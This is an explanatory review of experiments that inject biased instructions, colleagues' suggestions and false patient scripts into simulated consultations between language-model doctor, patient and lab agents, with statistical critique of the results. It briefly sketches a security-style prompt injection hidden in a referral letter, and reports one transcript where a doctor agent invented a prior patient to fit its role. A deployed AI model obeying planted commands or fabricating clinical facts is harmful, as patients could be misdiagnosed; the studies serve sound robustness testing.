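# How information injected into simulated doctor–patient dialogues changes the diagnoses of language model agents

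## Simulated clinics and the kinds of information injected into them

A simulated clinic is a test in which language models hold a medical consultation with one another. One model plays the doctor, and others play the patient, the laboratory and, in some versions, a consulting specialist. Researchers built such tests partly because written exams had become too easy. The best score by a language model on questions from the US medical licensing exam rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023 (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, *AgentClinic*, 2024). A doctor also has to ask for the patient history that an exam question provides all at once.

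Because the researchers write every instruction, they can also add a colleague's hunch or a patient's false symptom to the consultation, rerun the case and see whether the diagnosis changes. Text added for this purpose is called an injected prompt.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues ran an early conversational test, without injected information, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, turns a written case into a dialogue. A patient agent (a language model that holds the case history) answers questions in lay terms, and a grader agent checks the final diagnosis. Across 2,000 cases, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, chose the right answer from four options 82.0% of the time when it read the case and 62.7% of the time when it had to hold the conversation. Without answer options, it was right 48.6% and 26.4% of the time.

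Some of that loss came from having to piece together scattered replies. When Johri and colleagues rewrote everything the patient agent had revealed as a single paragraph, GPT-4's accuracy with four options recovered to 66.9%. Most of the gap to 82.0% remained, presumably because the missing facts never came up in the dialogue. Newer models are still less accurate when they must gather the evidence themselves. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 12.75% lower accuracy in this setting over 468 cases and 15 models.

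### How AgentClinic runs a consultation

Unlike CRAFT-MD, AgentClinic has a laboratory, and later experimenters have borrowed its cases and format. The peer-reviewed version, *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026), appeared in npj Digital Medicine in April 2026 and added four medical language models and three human physicians to the comparison.

Each case starts as an exam question from MedQA, a public collection of licensing-exam items. GPT-4 sorts the question's contents into a structured file, and the researchers check the result by hand. The file follows the pattern of the practical exams in which medical students examine actors, and its parts go to four different agents:

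- The doctor agent, the model under test, gets a one-line objective and very little else.
- The patient agent gets the history and symptoms, without the diagnosis. Its instructions limit it to one to three sentences per reply.
- The measurement agent gets the examination findings and test results, and releases them on request.
- The moderator gets the correct diagnosis.

The published benchmark has 215 such cases, plus further sets from hospital records and from the New England Journal of Medicine's image challenges.

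The doctor agent has 20 interactions, each consisting of one message from the doctor agent and one reply. Test requests count as interactions, just as questions do. The doctor agent's instructions include the number of interactions it has used. To finish, it writes "Diagnosis Ready" and names a disease. The moderator then answers Yes or No to whether the doctor agent's diagnosis and the correct diagnosis are the same disease. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still includes AgentClinic in this form.

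In an invented case, the correct diagnosis is Graves' disease, an autoimmune condition that makes the thyroid gland overactive. The doctor agent starts with a one-line instruction to evaluate a 31-year-old woman with palpitations and trembling hands. The patient agent has the rest of her story: she has lost six kilos despite a good appetite, feels uncomfortable in warm rooms, sleeps badly and has a stressful new job. The measurement agent has her test results, which are a pulse of 112, a heart tracing that is normal apart from the rate, thyroid blood results far outside the normal range, and the antibodies typical of Graves' disease.

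The doctor agent asks when the palpitations come, and the patient agent replies that they come at any hour, even at rest. The weight loss comes up a few questions later. The doctor agent requests the heart tracing on turn six, the thyroid values on turn eight and the antibodies on turn nine, and on turn ten it diagnoses Graves' disease. The moderator answers Yes, and the case counts as correct.

Grading would have been harder if the doctor agent had stopped a turn earlier with "overactive thyroid", because the moderator would have had to decide whether the right organ without the cause counts as the same disease. Schmidgall and colleagues defend using a model as judge by citing over 80% agreement between such judges and people, but that figure concerns preferences between answers, not matching disease names. They also did not test how much the scores depend on the moderator's model or wording.

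The measurement agent can report normal results for tests that are missing from the patient's file. If the doctor agent had ordered a thyroid ultrasound, which the invented file lacks, the measurement agent could have replied "Normal Readings" under its instructions, although the thyroid of a real patient with Graves' disease usually looks abnormal. *Hx2Dx* (2026) describes a newer arena that avoids this problem. Its data agent returns only results that the treating team obtained, and otherwise reports the test as unavailable.

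Real transcripts are less direct than the invented one. *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) includes a full AgentClinic consultation about myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. GPT-4, as the doctor agent, received the key antibody result at step 12 of 20, asked six more questions, and gave the correct diagnosis at step 19. GPT-3.5, an older model, diagnosed Guillain-Barré syndrome in the same case.

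### Where text can enter, and what kind

An experimenter could push the invented case towards panic disorder in several ways. Before the dialogue begins, the doctor agent's instructions can tell it that recent patients with these complaints mostly had panic attacks. The experimenter can also send the doctor agent a message before turn six in which a colleague recommends psychiatry, perhaps with reasons (she is young, she sleeps badly, she has a stressful job), or show it a clinician's written analysis that lists panic disorder and omits the thyroid. The experimenter can also rewrite the patient agent's script so that the palpitations come only on crowded trains.

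The last of these, a false script, differs from the rest because it alters the evidence itself, leaving only the laboratory results to check it against. When a colleague gives a wrong hint, the patient's account and the blood values stay intact, so good questioning can still expose the error.

The published experiments differ in who supplies the text, when it arrives, and what it contains. In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues wrote biases into the instructions of the doctor or patient agent, so the biases apply throughout the dialogue. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses a priming agent, a language model that writes a suggestion and inserts it before one of the doctor agent's turns. A rule places the suggestion at a fault point, where the doctor agent's working diagnosis has just shifted unusually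 far. In one transcript, the patient has a swelling on the neck, and the inserted message recommends considering dermatology, specifically cutaneous cysts, which was the right area.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) supplies a clinician's reasoning, either expert or adversarial, and tests the clinician's arguments with and without a rationale. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) simulates patients who give false information. In one script, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo falsely reports slurred speech and blurred vision, which point the doctor agent towards a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

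| Experiment | Speaker | Moment | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Standing instruction to doctor or patient agent | From the start | Biased |
| Liu and colleagues | Colleague | At a turn picked by a rule | Correct, incorrect or biased; with or without reasons |
| *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* | Clinician | Before the model answers | Expert or adversarial; with or without a rationale |
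| Luo and colleagues | Patient | Scripted from the start, emerging gradually | False, distorted or withheld facts |

The timing of an injection probably matters because an instruction in force from the start comes before any competing evidence, whereas by turn six the doctor agent has already heard information that may conflict with the message. An experimenter could fix the turn in advance, such as before the fifth question, to help separate the effect of the message from the effect of choosing a moment when the doctor agent is uncertain.

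These designs also include correct suggestions, because a drop in accuracy after wrong advice does not by itself show whether the model is especially susceptible to errors or simply follows whoever spoke last. A model that follows everyone should gain from good advice about as readily as it loses from bad advice, and a model that ignores everyone should not change in accuracy after either.

In the clinic experiments, a researcher controls every agent, and the added text is mostly a claim or an attitude, and sometimes a true claim. The model has to weigh this text, because a model that disregarded every colleague would be a poor doctor. This differs from "prompt injection" in computer security, where an attacker plants commands in text that a model will read. For example, an attacker might hide a command in a referral letter to drop the model's instructions and recommend a particular drug.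 The model should disregard such a command whatever it contains.

### How the experiments count

The basic measure is accuracy, the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis. To determine an injection's effect, researchers need a baseline run of the same case without the injected prompt.

If a doctor agent diagnoses 10 of 20 cases correctly in the baseline run and 9 of 20 after a misleading hint, its accuracy falls from 50% to 45%. The difference between the two percentages is 5 percentage points (pp). This is easy to confuse with the relative fall, which is 10% because the number of correct diagnoses drops from ten to nine. The effect of a single changed diagnosis also depends on the sample size, since it shifts accuracy by 5 pp with 20 cases but only 2 pp with 50.

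A paired comparison tracks each case through both runs. A net loss of one correct diagnosis could mean that one diagnosis changed from right to wrong, or that three changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which Luo and colleagues use, counts only the cases that changed and measures whether they favor one direction more than chance would explain. A split of three to two is no evidence that they do. A split of eight to zero would be, because a fair coin lands the same way eight times in a row less than 1% of the time. Some diagnoses may change between runs even without an injection, since language models can answer the same question differently, and repeating the baseline run would show how many.

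Top-k accuracy counts a case as correct if the right disease is among the doctor agent's first k candidates. If the doctor agent in the invented case ranks panic disorder first, Graves' disease second and an adrenal tumour third, the case counts as correct for top-3 accuracy but not for top-1. A wrong hint can therefore lower top-1 accuracy without changing top-3 accuracy, by moving the right disease from first place to second or third.

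### The score moves before anyone injects anything

With GPT-4 as the patient and no bias added, the doctor agents in AgentClinic correctly diagnosed between 4.5% (Llama 2 70B-chat) and 62.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of cases. GPT-4 scored 51.6% (rounded to 52% by Schmidgall and colleagues), while its successor, GPT-4o, scored only 34.2%. The three physicians averaged 54%, but the reported margin of ±28.5 is too wide for the comparison with humans to show much. Scores on the written MedQA questions only weakly predicted scores in the dialogue.

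GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the limit on interactions, falling from 52% with 20 interactions to 38% with 15 and 25% with 10. Part of the drop comes from consultations that ended without any diagnosis, so the 25% reflects missing diagnoses as well as wrong ones. *Hx2Dx* avoids this problem by forcing a diagnosis when the limit is reached. Accuracy was also lower with more than 20 interactions, at 48% with 25 and 43% with 30, which Schmidgall and colleagues attribute to the longer text the model had to process. Even with 20 interactions, GPT-4 drew out an average of only 67% of the relevant facts in a sample of cases, 72% when it got the diagnosis right and 63% when it did not.

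GPT-4's accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did, and 46% when the open model Mixtral did. GPT-3.5 patients more often repeated the question back without adding anything. I would not rely on the exact size of this effect, because the 95% confidence interval that Schmidgall and colleagues give for GPT-4, 44% to 58%, includes all three figures. The 25% accuracy at 10 interactions is far below that interval. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes a protocol that ties the patient's answers closely to the medical record. Under that protocol, changing the patient model changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points over 100 cases.

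The wording of the cases also matters, because whoever writes up a case usually knows how it ended. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that diagnosis was markedly easier from case text than from the structured information available when the patient first arrived, and that filtering out disease names did not remove the advantage. Exam questions very likely have the same problem, since their writers choose details that point to one answer.

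All of the AgentClinic figures above come from 2023 and 2024 models, and the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. Luo and colleagues tested five models current in early 2026 on 107 of the AgentClinic cases and found baseline accuracies between 69.4% and 90.6%. These results are only loosely comparable with the earlier 52%, because they used a different patient agent and kept only the 85 cases that at least one of the five models had solved. Counting the 22 discarded cases as failures would lower the range to roughly 55–72%, though many of those cases needed examination or imaging findings that the doctor agents could not obtain.

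On *KlinikeBench* (2026), another interactive test, the 2026 models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 90.7% and 87.4%. GPT-4o scored 66.4%, nearly twice its score in AgentClinic.

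## Bias instructions in force from the first turn

Bias instructions that stay in force throughout a consultation grew out of an experiment that used written questions rather than dialogue. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, a test made by adding one sentence to each of 1,273 MedQA questions. The sentence suggested a wrong answer and gave a reason of the sort that misleads human doctors, for example that a recent patient with similar symptoms had that disease. There was one version for each of seven cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment, such as giving too much weight to a recent case).

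All six models lost accuracy, by "between 10% and 26%" according to the published summary. The upper figure matches GPT-3.5, which fell from 49.7% to 23.9%, about what guessing would achieve with four or five options. The lower figure matches GPT-4, which at worst fell from 72.7% to roughly 62.5%, or 10.2 percentage points. The same article also gives this fall as 14.0%, which is the drop as a share of GPT-4's starting accuracy. Both models lost the most accuracy from the false consensus sentence, which told the model that it believed most of its colleagues favored the wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed when the sentence said that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer.

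In BiasMedQA the suggestion is always wrong, so the best policy is always to ignore it, which would not be true with real colleagues. This makes it harder to interpret the results of the remedies that Schmidgall and colleagues tried. When they showed GPT-4 two worked examples, one in which the model fell for the bias and one in which it did not, its average on the biased questions rose to 75.2%, higher than its score with no bias. The examples may have improved its judgment, but they may also have taught it to rule out whichever option the extra sentence named, which leaves fewer options to choose from.

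Biased sentences of this kind remain in use. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses them, among other methods, to provoke unfair or distorted advice in a set of 415 test items.

### Biased doctors and biased patients in AgentClinic

Schmidgall moved the method into dialogue because adding a single sentence to a question seemed unlike the way bias enters a consultation. AgentClinic has 23 biases, some cognitive and some implicit (unconscious associations with a patient's or doctor's race, gender, religion and so on). The doctor or patient agent is instructed to act out one of them. A patient agent might be told that it is uncomfortable with the doctor's sexual orientation and distrusts the doctor's judgment.

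Schmidgall and colleagues tested two models as the doctor agent:

| Doctor agent | Who received the bias | Kind of bias | Accuracy without and with bias | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Patient agent | Cognitive | 52% → 48% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | Doctor agent | Cognitive | 52% → 50.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 | Patient agent | Implicit | 52% → 51.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4 | Doctor agent | Implicit | 52% → 50.5% | 97.1% |
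| Mixtral | Patient agent | Cognitive | 37% → 35% | 94.5% |
| Mixtral | Doctor agent | Cognitive | 37% → 29% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral | Either, averaged | Implicit | 37% → 32.7% | 88.3% |

Normalized accuracy is the accuracy with bias divided by the accuracy without it. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor agent had a cognitive bias, which gives a normalized accuracy of 78.4%. The measure helps when comparing models that start from different levels. The same loss of 8 percentage points would have taken GPT-4 from 52% to 44%, a normalized accuracy of 85%. Like plain accuracy, normalized accuracy does not show how many individual diagnoses changed.

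GPT-4's losses are too small to interpret with confidence. The largest lowers its score to 48%, which is well inside the 44% to 58% interval around its unbiased score. The sample may also be smaller than the 215 cases described in the 2026 article, because the article's bias results match, to the decimal, those that Schmidgall and colleagues reported for 107 cases in their 2024 preprint. If they did not repeat the experiment, GPT-4's largest loss amounts to about four diagnoses and Mixtral's to eight or nine.

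The transcripts give some support to the larger effect in Mixtral. As a biased doctor agent, it sometimes fixated on the recent diagnosis in its instructions and ignored symptoms the patient agent mentioned later. GPT-4 kept asking questions when new facts did not fit its first idea. In the preprint, Schmidgall and colleagues found no observable signs of implicit bias in the GPT-4 dialogues, although accuracy had fallen by 1.5 pp. A drop that small, with no visible change in behavior, could easily be noise.

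### Thirty-three instructions for GPT-4.1

Hassan, Liu and colleagues tested a larger set of biases in *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses*, a workshop paper at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision. The doctor agent receives one of 22 cognitive or 11 implicit biases, or none. They reused AgentClinic's instructions for the doctor, patient and measurement agents and added a specialist. The doctor agent has up to 10 turns to question the patient and request tests, and can then discuss the case with the specialist for up to five more. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, plays every role.

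Each condition consists of 25 runs on MedQA cases and 25 on cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), whose images the agents do not see. Without bias, GPT-4.1 diagnosed 80% of the MedQA cases and 52% of the NEJM cases correctly. Premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before checking it, lowered accuracy the most on MedQA, by 32 percentage points. On NEJM, the largest drop was 28 points, under a bandwagon instruction stating that most physicians at the hospital diagnose these symptoms as cancer. Among the implicit biases, race lowered accuracy by 24 points on MedQA, and body weight lowered it by the same amount on NEJM. Hassan and colleagues also counted tests ordered and diagnoses considered, but neither count varied with the losses in accuracy.

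All 22 cognitive instructions reduced accuracy on both case sets, according to the paper's results table. Four representative biases had less uniform effects on GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Some models held steady, and some occasionally did better with a bias than without one. The newer Gemini versions were not clearly more robust than the oldest.

Hassan and colleagues mistakenly write in the discussion that anchoring (fixing on an early impression) lowered MedQA accuracy by 18%, but the table shows a fall from 80% to 76%. The 18% figure is close to the average for a group of biases that did not include anchoring.

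### Every comparison uses the same baseline

All 22 comparisons show a loss, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent losses would be. Within each case set, every instruction is compared with the same baseline of 25 runs, so if that baseline happened to come out high, every instruction would look harmful on that set.

The MedQA baseline was 20 correct diagnoses out of 25. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies compatible with that result, runs from 61% to 91%. Average accuracy across all 22 cognitive instructions was 66.9%, which is within that interval. If the baseline had been 17 correct instead of 20, seven of the cognitive instructions would have appeared to help, seven to make no difference, and only eight to do harm. On NEJM, the average was 40.2%, which is also within the interval around the baseline of 13 out of 25, about 33% to 70%.

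Luck probably does not fully explain the baseline's higher accuracy. If none of the 33 instructions had any effect, the baseline would be one of 34 equivalent conditions, with at most a one in 34 chance of having the highest accuracy with no ties. It did so on both case sets. This argument assumes that Hassan and colleagues chose the baseline cases the same way as the others, which they do not state. If they did, adding a bias instruction very likely lowered accuracy somewhat in general, but 25 baseline runs are too few to determine precisely by how much.

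Whether the bias itself caused the loss is a different matter. Hassan and colleagues print all 33 instructions in their supplement, and the instructions differ a good deal in what they suggest. Twelve of them push the doctor agent towards cancer, whatever the patient has. Two push it away from cancer. Eight describe a habit of mind without naming a disease, such as following standard protocol and overlooking rare possibilities. The 11 implicit ones tell the doctor agent that it is uncomfortable with the patient and distrusts the patient's judgment. Averaging the reported accuracies within these groups gives the following:

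| Instruction to the doctor agent | Number | MedQA | NEJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Towards cancer | 12 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| Away from cancer | 2 | 66.0% | 38.0% |
| Cognitive, no disease named | 8 | 66.5% | 39.5% |
| Implicit | 11 | 67.3% | 38.9% |

The instructions that name cancer did not lower the doctor agent's accuracy more than those that name no disease. A larger drop would be expected if the agent had been adopting the suggested disease, although cancer may have been the right answer in a few cases, which would hide part of the effect. The pattern looks more like a general effect of adding a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT" to the agent's instructions, a baseline score that happened to be high, or both. Repeating the baseline several times and adding a control with a neutral paragraph of the same length would help separate these explanations.

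The evidence for the ranking of individual biases is even weaker. Premature closure had the lowest accuracy on MedQA but did slightly better than the average cognitive instruction on NEJM, and the bandwagon instruction showed the reverse pattern. Instructions with nearly the same meaning also produced different results. On NEJM, accuracy was 24% (six of 25 runs) with the instruction that most physicians at the hospital diagnosed cancer, 32% (eight of 25) with the instruction that most colleagues believed it was cancer, and 44% (11 of 25) with the instruction that most doctors diagnosed similar symptoms as cancer. GPT-4.1 may be that sensitive to wording, but with samples this small, chance could explain the differences.

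### Obeying a role or giving way to a bias

The results would be hard to interpret even with larger samples. The premature closure instruction states that the doctor agent has quickly decided the patient has cancer and has stopped considering other possibilities, so an agent that then diagnoses cancer has done what the instruction described. A human doctor who closes a case too early has received no such instruction and usually believes the diagnosis is sound.

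Every instruction in the set ends by stating that its content affects how the doctor agent interacts with the patient, so even those that look more like information direct the model to behave differently. The recency bias instruction, for example, otherwise only reports that another doctor recently diagnosed a similar patient with cancer, a fact the model could have considered and set aside.

One published transcript suggests that GPT-4.1 was playing the part of a biased doctor. Under recency bias, the doctor agent tells the patient agent that the symptoms resemble a case of viral myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, that it saw earlier in the week. The printed recency instruction mentions a cancer patient and a different doctor. Hassan and colleagues did try other wordings, but unless this run used one of them, the model made up the myocarditis patient to fit the role.

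A model can also refuse to act out a bias, as GPT-4 openly did in 25 of 215 AgentClinic dialogues with the gender-bias instruction. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that safety training makes GPT-4 a poor stand-in for a biased human doctor, and they warn that a model that refuses to act out a bias may still have it. GPT-4's small losses in accuracy may therefore reflect its unwillingness to take part as much as its resistance to misleading ideas. A stated refusal is also not a reliable sign of how a model will then perform. In the preprint, they describe Mixtral adding a note that disowned the racial bias and promised the best possible care, but Mixtral's accuracy fell considerably more than GPT-4's.

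Role obedience is clearest in the patient agents. After each dialogue, Schmidgall and colleagues asked the patient agent to rate its confidence in the doctor from 1 to 10. Patient agents instructed to believe in their own diagnosis gave ratings 4.7 points lower than unbiased ones, and most implicit biases also lowered the ratings substantially. The instruction to distrust the doctor was still in force when the patient agent gave its rating, so giving a low rating was close to repeating the instruction.

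Biasing the patient agent has an advantage when a study measures the doctor agent's accuracy, because the doctor agent isn't told to act biased. Any loss of accuracy comes from how it handles a patient with a fixed idea, or from what the patient leaves out. In AgentClinic, GPT-4's accuracy fell most when the patient was biased, from 52% to 48%.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used the same arrangement on a larger scale, with three runs of 1,273 MedQA cases for each of six models. Their patient agent insists on a wrong diagnosis from the start and plays down the facts against it, but still mentions them. After three rounds of dialogue, the doctor agent chooses among four options. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8% for GPT-4o and from 64.0% to 25.0% for GPT-3.5, with a standard deviation below 1 percentage point between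 runs. At this sample size, a lucky baseline cannot explain such losses. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points for o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning.

Zuo and colleagues also counted how many of the wrong answers matched the patient's preferred diagnosis. The share was 81.0% for GPT-3.5 and 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the lowest of the six models. If errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, the share would be one third, but that baseline is too low because Zuo and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong option for the patient agent, and a model would pick that one more often even without encouragement. A fair baseline would be the share of errors that land on the same option when the patient is unbiased. The option's plausibility could account for much of Gemini 1.5 Pro's excess over one third, but it is much harder to explain GPT-3.5's 81.0% that way, because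 its accuracy also fell by 39 pp.

Instructions to the doctor agent remain worth testing because a hospital or software company that deploys such a model writes standing instructions for it, and a careless sentence about what patients with palpitations usually turn out to have would apply to every consultation. The hazard is that the model follows the sentence, and it matters little whether the model also believes it. The test sentences would have to resemble what a hospital might write, and some would have to be true, to show whether the model also loses accuracy when it ignores good local knowledge.

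Under premature closure on MedQA, GPT-4.1 got 13 of 25 diagnoses wrong. Hassan and colleagues do not report how many of those 13 were cancer diagnoses, but that count from the existing runs could answer part of the question. If most were cancer, the doctor agent took its diagnosis from the instruction. If the errors were scattered over other diseases, the instruction probably disrupted the consultation without steering the agent toward cancer.

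## Suggestions injected when the working diagnosis is unstable

Liu et al. simulated a colleague making a suggestion halfway through a consultation, when it competes with everything the patient has already told the doctor. Their doctor agent starts with ordinary instructions and later receives a single message suggesting what to consider. The agent is never told to act biased, so role-playing cannot explain a change of diagnosis, as it could if standing instructions told the agent to be biased.

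### How the experiment picks its moment

The set-up is much the same as in the experiment by Hassan and colleagues, with a priming agent added. GPT-4.1 plays all five parts, and the instructions for the patient and measurement agents come from Schmidgall and colleagues. The doctor agent has 10 turns with the patient and up to five with a specialist.

The doctor agent has to end every turn with its single best diagnosis so far, unlike the one in AgentClinic. This record shows how the diagnosis develops, but keeping it may also influence the diagnosis, since a model that has written "panic disorder" three times could be slower to abandon it. The baseline run has the same requirement, so the comparison is still fair.

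To measure how far the diagnosis moves from one turn to the next, Liu and colleagues convert each diagnosis into an embedding, a list of numbers in which phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of successive lists a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

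Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for the invented patient with Graves' disease. Suppose the first number stands for hormones and the second for mental health:

| Turn | Working diagnosis | Embedding | Similarity to the turn before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Panic disorder | (1, 4) | |
| 4 | Panic disorder | (1, 4) | 1.00 |
| 5 | Overactive thyroid | (4, 1) | 0.47 |
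| 6 | Graves' disease | (5, 1) | 0.999 |

The value for turn 5 is (1 × 4 + 4 × 1) / (√17 × √17), or 8/17. The move from overactive thyroid to Graves' disease counts as only a small change, because Graves' disease is a cause of overactive thyroid and their lists are nearly parallel.

Liu and colleagues ran all 214 of their MedQA cases without any suggestion and set a threshold of 0.5462, the similarity below which the lowest tenth of turns fell. Turns below this threshold are fault points, and if a case has several, they use the one with the lowest similarity. In the example, turn 5 is the only fault point. They then rerun the case with a message inserted before the doctor agent's turn. This works only if the second run matches the first until the message is inserted, so they set the model's randomness close to zero. They report that repeated runs gave the same sequence of diagnoses.

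The threshold is relative, so a tenth of the turns will fall below it however steady the model is. The number of fault points therefore does not measure how unstable GPT-4.1 is. The value 0.5462 also depends on the embedding model, which the article does not name.

Liu and colleagues describe fault points as the moments when the doctor agent is most open to outside influence, but their rule detects only large changes in the diagnosis. Such a change can be a good sign. In the example, the doctor agent may have changed its diagnosis at turn 5 because the patient agent mentioned losing weight. Many of the fault points fall on turns 2 and 3, when the doctor agent has very little information, and on turn 11, when the specialist joins. A separate comparison is needed to show whether a suggestion has more effect at fault points than at other turns.

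### Four kinds of suggestion

The priming agent knows the correct diagnosis and the conversation so far. It writes a message that names an area of medicine and a narrower subcategory, either correct or incorrect, and in half of the conditions it adds two or three sentences of reasons. Liu and colleagues tested each kind on 50 cases:

| Suggestion at the fault point | Correct final diagnoses | Top-1 accuracy |
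|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Correct | 28 | 56% |
| Correct, with reasons | 30 | 60% |
| Incorrect | 24 | 48% |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 24 | 48% |

Liu and colleagues conclude from a "near-symmetry" in these results that the system is as sensitive to misleading input as to helpful input, but the table doesn't support that very well. Baseline accuracy was exactly 50%, with 25 right diagnoses and 25 wrong ones, so correct and incorrect suggestions could each have changed up to 25. Correct suggestions raised the number of right diagnoses by three and five, while incorrect suggestions lowered it by one each time. If the pattern is real, GPT-4.1 gave somewhat more weight to correct suggestions than to incorrect ones.

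Top-3 and top-5 accuracy rose above the baseline after all four kinds of suggestion, including the incorrect ones. This may be because any outside suggestion prompts the doctor agent to review its list of candidates, and a longer or more varied list is more likely to include the right disease.

In the 2026 abstract, Liu and colleagues claim improvements of up to 40%. That figure cannot refer to these 50 cases, where the largest gain is 10 percentage points. Gains of around 40% appear only in smaller sets of cases with a much lower baseline. They gave the same figure in the version they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, where they concluded that well-placed suggestions "can substantially enhance" diagnostic systems. In the 2026 abstract, they conclude more cautiously that such suggestions "may provide a mechanism" for improvement.

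### One wrong suggestion dropped, another followed

A wrong suggestion had different effects in two of the published transcripts. In the first, a patient has confusion, fever and stiffness, and the doctor agent has begun talking to a neurologist. The inserted message recommends considering viral encephalitis, a brain infection, and notes that all three symptoms fit. The doctor agent replies that encephalitis is an important consideration, but that neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, "remains a strong possibility" because the patient is rigid and sweating and has long taken the antipsychotic haloperidol. The agent then diagnoses neuroleptic malignant syndrome.

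Liu and colleagues treat this as an example of a wrong cue destabilising the reasoning. It can also be read as good practice, since a physician who heard "encephalitis" about a feverish, confused patient ought to consider it, and the word "remains" suggests that the drug reaction was already the leading diagnosis.

The second transcript has a worse outcome, as the doctor agent misses Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells and stool cannot pass normally. The patient is a baby, and the patient agent speaks for it in the first person, reporting that "my mom thinks I have been gaining weight" despite feeding less. The clues to the disease were constipation, a late first stool and abnormal bowel movements. The injected message suggests childhood abdominal tumours because the baby has a swollen belly and feeds poorly, without clear signs of infection or a blocked gut.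 The doctor agent then asks about lumps in the abdomen, bruising, bleeding and pallor, and considers two childhood cancers.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between accepted and rejected suggestions to timing and plausibility. They contrast the encephalitis suggestion with a suggestion of diabetes that the doctor agent ignored for a patient with a rectal mass and bleeding. The two transcripts above point to another factor. When the encephalitis message arrived, the doctor agent already knew about the haloperidol and could check the suggestion against it. In the baby's case, the suggestion influenced which questions the doctor agent asked next. The patient has only 10 turns, so each question about tumours leaves one fewer turn for questions about the bowels.

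Even this failure may have had little to do with the suggestion. The transcript comes without its baseline run, so the doctor agent may have missed Hirschsprung disease without it too. Liu and colleagues' breakdown by age shows no correct diagnoses for infants under any of the four kinds of suggestion, even when the suggestion was correct. If this baby was among those infants, the case was probably too hard for GPT-4.1 in this setting, whatever the suggestion.

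### What 50 cases can show

A correct suggestion without reasons raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, or three cases in 50. Liu and colleagues report no statistical test, but McNemar's test applies because they ran the same cases with and without suggestions. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of ways to assess medical AI, describes the test as suited to comparing two classifiers on one dataset.

The test looks only at the cases that changed. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the direction of each change were a coin toss, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. With n changed cases, of which m went in the less common direction, the exact version is:

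p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n, and the factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction.

Liu and colleagues give only the totals, so the number of changed cases is unknown. The 6-point gain is most favorable if three diagnoses improved and none got worse. Then n = 3 and m = 0, and p = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, the probability that three coin tosses all land the same way. If eight cases had improved and five had got worse, the gain would still be 6 points, but p would be 0.58.

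The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios. At a threshold of 5%, the exact version gave false alarms in fewer than 4% of comparisons even in the worst scenario, so it also misses more real effects than it should. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed and never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. Applied to gains of the size in this experiment, the two versions give:

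| Improved / worsened | Net gain in 50 cases | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 6 pp | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 8 / 5 | 6 pp | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 / 0 | 10 pp | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 / 1 | 10 pp | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 6 / 0 | 12 pp | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 / 1 | 12 pp | 0.070 | 0.039 |

With the exact test, p can fall below 0.05 only if the net change is at least six cases, and none of the suggestions changed top-1 accuracy by that much. With mid-p, the 10-point gain from correct suggestions with reasons would fall below 0.05 only if no case got worse.

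Comparing correct with incorrect suggestions is more promising than comparing either with the baseline, because both interrupt the dialogue at the same turn and in the same form and differ only in content. When the suggestions came with reasons, the agent diagnosed 30 cases correctly after correct suggestions and 24 after incorrect ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap could be statistically significant if very few cases were diagnosed correctly only after the incorrect suggestion. Liu and colleagues could settle this by publishing the results for each case.

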